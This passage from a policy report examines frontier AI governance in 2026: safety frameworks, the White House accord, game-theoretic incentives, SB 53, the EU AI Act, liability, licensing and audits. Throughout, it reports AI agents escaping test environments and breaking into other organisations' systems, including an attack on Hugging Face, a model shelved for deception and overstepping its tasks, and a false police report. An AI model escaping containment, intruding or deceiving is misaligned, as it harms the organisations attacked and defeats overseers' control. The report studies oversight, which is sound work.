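In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) credits the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear triggers and firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But the frameworks deal with one kind of hazard at a time. None has a plan for a hacking incident that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or for a model that copies itself out of the company's computers but fails to improve itself. Anthropic's policy also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them.

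*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them, and they draw on practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored poorly, which the researchers accept may be natural in such a young field. They are more critical of the vague wording, which makes it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its promises. The number of frameworks is also disappointing, because if only twelve companies had published one, at least four of the Seoul signatories had not.

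Neither study shows whether companies follow their frameworks. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence on an earlier set of promises, while Stelling and colleagues judged the quality of the frameworks as written. Checking whether a company follows its framework would require access to its internal records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a reviewer could turn each commitment into specific controls and check those.

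### The Accord on Super Intelligence

By the summer of 2026 the industry was under pressure to promise more. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. In July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to create international tools to slow AI development if it began to escape human control.

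On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Elon Musk (xAI, part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of promises, did not sign. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its text fills one page, and the signatures take up a second (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

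The page describes "four layers of controls and audits" that each company should have. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording of each. The first layer is a set of internal controls, during training and after release, on what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company deals with their findings.

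If Heron tried to leave its test environment, a monitoring system in the first layer should raise an alarm. The internal team would check whether the alarm went off in time and whether engineers had closed the gap. The outside auditor might then find that the alarm detects one escape route but misses two others. If executives wanted to release Heron anyway, the board committee would have the auditor's report and the right to object.

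This is a sensible design, and the first layer addresses loss of control, which the government's cyber threshold does not. But its effect depends almost entirely on how each company carries it out. The Accord contains no ability thresholds and no promise to halt, which makes it weaker in that respect than the Seoul commitments. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the Accord mentions no consequences for a company that fails to comply. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

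Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin points to the phrase "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. Martin finds "will" only in the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards. This reading is slightly too harsh, since the Accord ends by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the original text sets no deadline, and the end-of-year deadline that the companies later accepted applies only to the third layer.

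Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". House Speaker Mike Johnson described the document more modestly as a statement of principles. The companies would find it difficult to police each other, because none of the four layers gives one company access to another's records.

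Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards an industry standard, but one that leaves questions open. The signatories disagree about how much they have settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

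### Why promises are hard to keep under competition

Even a sincere developer may break a promise if its rivals profit from its restraint. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, shows why. Suppose Heron's developer and one rival are each about to release a model. Each can test fully or skip some tests to release sooner. The table gives the benefit to each company in arbitrary units, with Heron's developer first.

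| | Rival tests fully | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron's developer tests fully** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **Heron's developer skips** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

A company that skips alone reaches the market first and gets 8, while the careful company loses customers and gets 3. If both skip, neither gains a lead and both face a higher risk of an accident, so each gets 4.

Heron's developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, skipping brings 8 and testing brings 6. If the rival skips, skipping brings 4 and testing brings 3. The rival can reason the same way, so both companies skip and get 4, although both would have got 6 if they had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to test doesn't change these payoffs.

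A penalty for skipping tests changes the payoffs. The company subtracts the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine (in the same units as the payoffs), from the benefit of skipping. If its rival tests, skipping is worth 8 minus the expected penalty and testing is worth 6, so testing is better once the expected penalty exceeds 2. If its rival skips, an expected penalty above 1 is enough, so one above 2 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does.

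An expected penalty below 1 changes nothing. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each company wants to do the opposite of the other, so one will probably test while the other skips testing and takes the market.

The chance of detection matters as much as the fine. If a company gains 2 by breaking a promise, a fine of 10 deters it only if the government catches more than one offender in five. If the government catches only one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 200, which might bankrupt the company. For a promise such as protecting model weights, where most companies publish no evidence, the chance of detection may be close to zero, and even an enormous fine would achieve little.

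Companies can sometimes solve the problem without a government, because they release models repeatedly. Suppose two companies each test until the other skips testing, then skip in every later round. The first to skip gets 8 in that round and 4 in each later one, instead of 6 every time, so it gains 2 once and loses 2 in every round after that. Testing is the better choice if a company values each round at least half as much as the one before. This could be how companies "police each other", and the regular meetings promised in the Accord might help. But each company has to be able to see whether the other tested. The arrangement also fails if one company thinks that getting ahead once would win the whole contest, because it then expects no later rounds.

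The numbers in the game are invented, and real payoffs may be more favorable to careful testing. Testing takes time, but it can also win customers such as hospitals and banks, which want reliable models. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says a company will move resources to safety when the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on making models more capable. That standard is hard to meet for companies that need growth. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a leaked filing.

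Mengesha adds that nobody knows exactly how much risk is too much, a difficulty the table leaves out. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they were unsure where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI developers also disagree about where the danger point is, and each can tell itself that one more release is safe.

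### Two decisions in 2026

Anthropic was among the developers whose safety frameworks promised a halt if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitments that required it to pause even if its competitors did not.

The change is easy to understand from the game, in which a developer that stops while its rivals continue gets 3. The world may also get models from less careful companies in the meantime. Anthropic also kept arguing for restraint. In September, Amodei published an essay on slowing frontier AI development that proposed, among other things, that the government waive antitrust rules so the companies could work together on safety. It is consistent for a company to want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone.

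There are also good reasons to object. A promise to pause is meant to hold even when pausing hurts the company, and competition is the main reason it would. In Freshfields' summary, the Seoul pledge that Anthropic signed in 2024 has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company", citing the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. Anthropic did at least change its written promise, so critics knew what it had given up and could criticise it more easily than if it had kept the promise on paper and ignored it in practice.

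OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a month before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. No law required OpenAI to withhold it. The news came out the day before the White House meeting, so the decision cannot be credited to the Accord.

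This is evidence that a developer's own rules can stop a release, but it is less clear how far that applies to other dangers. OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical reasons to hold the model back, because a model that deceives its users and strays from its tasks is a poor product. Customers would be less likely to notice if a model were slightly too helpful to someone making a pathogen. The delay was also fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

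OpenAI's record that autumn was mixed. Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the Accord, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety concerns raised by staff some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The company had been publicly embarrassed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". In the game, a scandal of that size may work like a penalty above 2, in which case OpenAI's restraint may weaken once people stop paying attention.

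### What promises can do without penalties

A promise can set a standard for respectable companies even if breaking it carries no fine. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, though most countries had no law requiring them. The summit was not the only cause, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions in 2023. But a frontier developer without a framework now has to explain why to its customers, its staff and reporters.

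Lawmakers can also copy developers' promises into law. Stelling and colleagues point out that new legislation, including the laws in California and New York, increasingly builds safety frameworks into its reporting requirements. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the building blocks of a future federal system. The Accord's signatories similarly accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

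A court might use the Accord before Congress does. If a model causes harm and the victims sue, a judge may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The plaintiffs could show that six leading companies had agreed in writing that every frontier developer should have an outside auditor. The wording that Martin criticises would help them, because "each company should" describes good practice for the whole industry, including companies that did not sign, while "we will" binds only the signatories.

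Written promises also make failures easier to expose. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because the commitments were written down, and an employee who objects to a rushed release can point to the company's own framework. This works best when the promise is specific, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to have "robust" controls. If a framework states that two named executives must approve a test report before release, an employee can show that they did not.

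Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment may create the illusion of significant action. It may also take the place of a law. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far, but it creates no new legal requirements. A legislator who would have voted for binding rules might reasonably wait to see whether the companies keep their word, which could take a long time if they don't have to publish the evidence.

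Vague promises are also safer for the companies that make them. Mengesha argues that developers resist precise triggers because ambiguity preserves their freedom and their bargaining power with regulators. Legal penalties could strengthen this incentive. If a law punishes a developer only for breaking its own framework, a company with strict, detailed rules runs a greater legal risk than one that promises little. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying the minimum that a framework must contain.

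## What does the law require of developers, and who pays when harm is done?

A government can require developers to take steps before any harm occurs, such as publishing a safety framework, and fine those that don't. It can also let people sue for compensation if a model harms them. Most of the duties are similar to the voluntary promises that preceded them, while the law on compensation is mostly older than frontier AI.

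### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

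Outsiders can't easily tell which models pass the computing threshold, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, relies on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, these estimates put only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above the threshold, though newer models may well exceed it too.

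A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and the risks of using a model inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The law also covers incident reports and whistleblowers.

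All this concerns only "catastrophic" risk as the statute defines it. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. If Heron's developer foresaw only that its model might cause $300 million of damage to hospitals, SB 53 would not require it to do anything about that risk.

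Under SB 53, unlike under the Seoul commitments, a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. But the developer still chooses its own thresholds and can change them. It can also drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The law is meant partly to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and public bodies check the companies' claims. Checking is the harder part because a company can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, and only the attorney general can sue for a fine.

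California relied on older laws when it took a frontier developer to court. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

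Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. No court has ruled on these claims. The state can use the older laws to seek an injunction, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine.

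### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the final version will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

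Unlike SB 53, the amended act gives a financial regulator, the New York Department of Financial Services, broad power to write and enforce detailed rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. This power may matter more than the size of the fines, because a regulator can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

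Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, SB 315. It resembles the other two but makes outside evaluation compulsory.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to CSIS. Since August 2025, every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. The European Commission's AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. American legislators considered giving California's attorney general a similar power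 but dropped the idea.

The Act describes these four duties only broadly, so a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Developers that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has the same duties and must find another way to persuade the AI Office that it meets them. The code also covers risks that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

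The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall models. Article 101 of the Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is very little time for a contested investigation, so it is too early to judge how strict it will be.

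### China

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information and prevent prohibited output, including content that threatens state power. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any chatbot could, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

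In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has made companies register such services before launch. An official technical standard calls for companies to check samples of their training data and build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it acted against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other products.

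So a state can make AI companies wait for permission, at least if it controls its internet as tightly as China does. But the assessment mostly covers what a chatbot tells the public. The Measures exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental models of that kind.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. Much of the federal debate has been about whether states may pass their own. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters then tried to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws, and 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to object, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office).

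In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a light-touch national law that would override present and future state laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law.

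OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, but only as part of a stronger federal system. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposes making the shared requirements of SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law national and adding compulsory government testing. States would keep their powers over matters such as child safety and electricity. Anthropic supported SB 53 as a bill, and in June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year ban as too blunt. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta has warned against giving Congress sole authority, given its gridlock on data protection and AI.

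The three existing state laws are so similar that a company can use much the same documents for all of them, though developers have a fair complaint about the prospect of fifty different laws. The case for a federal override therefore depends on what would replace the state laws. OpenAI's plan would give developers more duties than they have now, while a light federal law could leave them with fewer.

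### What a fine means to a large developer

Suppose Heron's developer has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, which is about $130,000 a minute. The maximum fine under SB 53, $1 million per violation, would cost it just under eight minutes' revenue. Three percent of its annual revenue is $2.04 billion, or about eleven days' worth.

Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by skipping a test that its framework requires. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine.

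| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $2.04 billion |
| Equivalent revenue | About 8 minutes | About 11 days |
| Chance of a maximum fine needed to cancel a $50 million gain | Impossible, even at 100% | About 2.5% |

The gap between California's and the EU's maximum penalties may be smaller in practice. A company could commit several violations at once, although California would have to prove 2,040 of them to match the EU maximum. The EU also bases its cap on the previous financial year's turnover, so the cap can be far too low for a fast-growing company. For example, Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would give a maximum of only $138 million.

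Amendments to SB 53 cut its cap from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Even the higher cap would have equaled only about 77 minutes of this developer's revenue.

A small fine may still make a company publish a report, because a report costs little and a public finding that the company broke the law would be embarrassing. The same fine is much less likely to make the company delay a profitable release.

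### Negligence and strict liability

Compensation can cost a developer far more than a fine, because the amount depends on the harm. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as an inequality in 1947. A party is careless if it skips a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss it would prevent, and L is the size of that loss. Suppose a filter for Heron costs $10 million and would reduce the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The filter would prevent an expected loss of $20 million, so a reasonable developer would install it. If the disaster happened despite the filter, a developer that had otherwise been careful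 would owe nothing under negligence and $20 billion under strict liability.

Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide what reasonable care is, which helps in a field with few settled standards. The developer also has to consider whether to release the model at all. Suppose Heron would bring $25 million in profit but cause $30 million in expected harm even with every sensible precaution. A careful developer would still gain from releasing it under negligence, but under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm and could expect to lose $5 million.

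Much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer. If Heron helps researchers find a drug, most of the value goes to patients. A company that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. A negligence rule discourages useful but risky products less, but it leaves some victims without compensation.

American courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products, but it is unsettled how far either category covers AI models. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

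### When a criminal uses the model

Proof is especially hard when someone else misused the model. If a gang uses Heron to shut down a hospital and demand a ransom, the hospital has to show that the gang used Heron, but the developer holds the conversation records. If the gang ran a downloaded copy on its own computers, the developer may have no records either.

The hospital must also show that the developer's conduct made a difference, but the gang might have succeeded with another model. The developer will probably argue that the gang's crime relieves it of responsibility. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and a published safety framework with a chapter on hacking is good evidence that the developer foresaw it. The hospital would still have to show what the developer should have done differently.

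Even with good statistics, the usual test for causation can make a developer pay for too little harm or too much. Civil courts generally ask whether something was more likely than not a cause of the harm. Suppose gangs would have attacked 200 hospitals in a year without Heron, but attack 300 with it. If no hospital can learn more about its own case, the chance that Heron made the difference is 100 in 300, so every hospital loses and the developer pays nothing for the 100 extra attacks. If attacks rise to 500 instead, the chance is 300 in 500, or 60%. Every hospital can then win, and the developer pays for all 500 attacks, including the 200 that would have happened anyway.

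A court could avoid both results by making the developer pay each hospital a share of its loss equal to the probability that Heron was responsible. Courts have accepted this only in limited kinds of cases. Access to the developer's records would help more often, and legislators could provide for it without choosing between negligence and strict liability.

### Insurance and very large losses

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If Heron's developer has $20 billion in assets, a $200 billion disaster costs it no more than a $20 billion one, because either would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance would make an insurer's money available for compensation too. It would also give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge higher premiums if they were poor, so carelessness would cost the developer money even before an accident.

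Insurance works by pooling separate risks. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and will very rarely see more than twenty. But if all the hospitals use Heron and a single flaw would disable them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must now be able to pay $10 billion in a single year.

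In its November 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (cited in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Insurers also have little history to base prices on and only a handful of frontier developers to insure.

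A law could require developers to carry insurance up to a fixed amount, with an industry fund or the state paying for losses above it, much as the United States does for nuclear reactors. That would be workable for losses in the low billions. For larger losses, developers would have to pay a realistic price for the state's guarantee, or taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest part of the business.

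### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to act before a catastrophe happens. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to halt further development. They seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta used against OpenAI four days later.

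The plaintiffs build much of their case from the companies' own statements. They quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and that these systems are already breaking the law. Their examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

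These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but the plaintiffs must prove more than knowledge. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property because of the practice; the attorney general does not. The companies can also point out that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk in 2025 and chose to regulate development rather than forbid it. That answer is incomplete, because under SB 53 a developer that meets its duties must still obey other laws.

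A judge would probably hesitate to stop five companies while their rivals elsewhere carried on. An order to contain test models properly would be much easier to justify. Even if the plaintiffs lose, they may obtain internal records that regulators have not seen.

### Licensing

Licensing would require a developer to show that a model was safe enough before training or releasing it. Governments already regulate new medicines and airliners this way. The case for licensing is strongest where compensation would fail, as in a disaster that kills the victims and bankrupts the company. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

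The main objection is that regulators cannot yet estimate a model's risk reliably, so a cautious official could refuse every application and a compliant one could approve them all. Large developers could also afford the paperwork more easily than new competitors. An administration could favour its friends, and the customer-by-customer approvals of June 2026 give critics some reason to worry about that.

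Licensing is also hard to time. Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from models still in testing. If developers needed a licence before training instead, officials would have to decide whether to grant it before anyone knew what the model could do.

OpenAI now proposes a weaker requirement. Developers would have to submit the most capable models to the Commerce Department's testing centre for evaluation before release, once the centre had enough expertise and staff. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block the model, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The centre might miss many deadlines on its present budget, and the requirement would then have little effect.

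Compulsory testing still seems a better first step than a general licence, provided Congress funds it. Officials would gain experience in judging models, and outsiders could see whether developers ignored the officials' advice. A veto over a small class of models would be easier to defend after a few years of testing than it is now.

### Why the modest laws passed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on operators of large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Newsom objected that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to the largest models,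 so industry opposition probably explains more of why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and later removed it. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement, while those in Illinois kept theirs.

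CSIS finds that the bills that become law mirror what companies already do, while the most demanding bills fail. Laws that mirror existing practice are feasible because they require little extra work from a careful developer and do not require officials to judge whether a model is safe. For the same reason, they probably change little at companies that already had good frameworks. They are more useful against a company that would otherwise publish nothing or quietly abandon its rules.

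The Hugging Face attack has given supporters of stricter rules a stronger argument. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower one. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend to legislators each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and companies it covers, but it does not have to review the $1 million cap.

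## Who should check the developers: auditors, an industry body or state examiners?

A developer can publish a safety framework and then ignore it, so someone outside the company has to check whether it is followed. The six companies behind the Accord on Super Intelligence have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois has made outside evaluation compulsory. But the Accord does not specify how much the auditors may see, and a company can look for an auditor who will be lenient.

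### What an audit examines

An audit is broader than a model test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors need non-public information to do this.

At Heron's developer, auditors might begin with documents, such as the full risk assessment behind the published summary and the record of who approved the release. They would repeat some of the company's tests to check the results. They would also examine the live system by turning Heron's filters off and on, trying to get around them, and confirming that the model under audit is the one customers use. Staff interviews matter because documents can't show how people behave. For example, if a policy lets the safety team delay a release, auditors would need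 to ask the team whether anyone has felt able to do so.

Auditors also need to know how the company uses its chips. If the models they know about account for only two-thirds of its computing power, the company may be using the rest to run a model it hasn't disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can mislead. Engineers may use an internal version of Heron with fewer restrictions than the public one. The developer may connect Heron to a new tool a week after the audit. The public service may be well defended while the model's weights are stored on a vulnerable server. Audit findings should therefore lapse automatically once their assumptions are no longer true.

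### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors have access to more information and rely less on unverified claims.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can establish | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Some errors in claims about one system | Possible already |
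| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key models; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | Errors in the company's wider practices, with less reliance on its word | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the inside of all models; authority to examine any concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
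| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and management | Absence of serious deception, with enough confidence to support a treaty | Not yet feasible |

Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but will probably miss a careful fraud. Suppose Heron's developer reports 200 test results and the auditors repeat 20 of the tests, chosen at random. If ten of the results are wrong through carelessness, the auditors will find at least one about two times in three. If the company has falsified only the result that would have stopped the release, the auditors have a 10% chance of finding it. They can improve the odds by picking the most important tests, but a dishonest company can guess which those are.

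Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Both seem worthwhile, since a careless company can do plenty of damage without lying. But audits cannot yet give a government proof that would hold up against a company determined to deceive it.

### The audits so far

Developers have allowed only modest audits. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its model would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but questioned some of the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, though their co-authors include METR staff.

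Outside experts also reviewed the safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI had retrained the model as a criminal might, to find out how dangerous it could become. OpenAI gave the reviewers a draft of its study and unpublished details of its methods, then acted on about half of their recommendations. The reviewers' mandate covered only this study, not the rest of the company.

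The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found some of OpenAI's models too willing to help with misuse, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions. A rival has the skill to test models well and no wish to be lenient, but it also has a commercial reason to find fault.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary customer. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits but finds that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

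### Auditors whom the developer hires

The four main designs differ in who appoints and pays the checker, and in what the checker can demand.

| Design | Model elsewhere | Who appoints and pays | What the checker can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors | Company accounts | The developer | Whatever the contract or a law allows |
| Industry body | US securities trading | Member companies pay; the body sends its own staff | Members' records, under threat of fines or expulsion |
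| Federally funded research centres | Federal approval of cloud services | The government | Nothing, while developers take part voluntarily |
| Resident examiners | Banks and nuclear power plants | The government appoints; industry fees could pay | Full access to sites and models, if Congress grants it |

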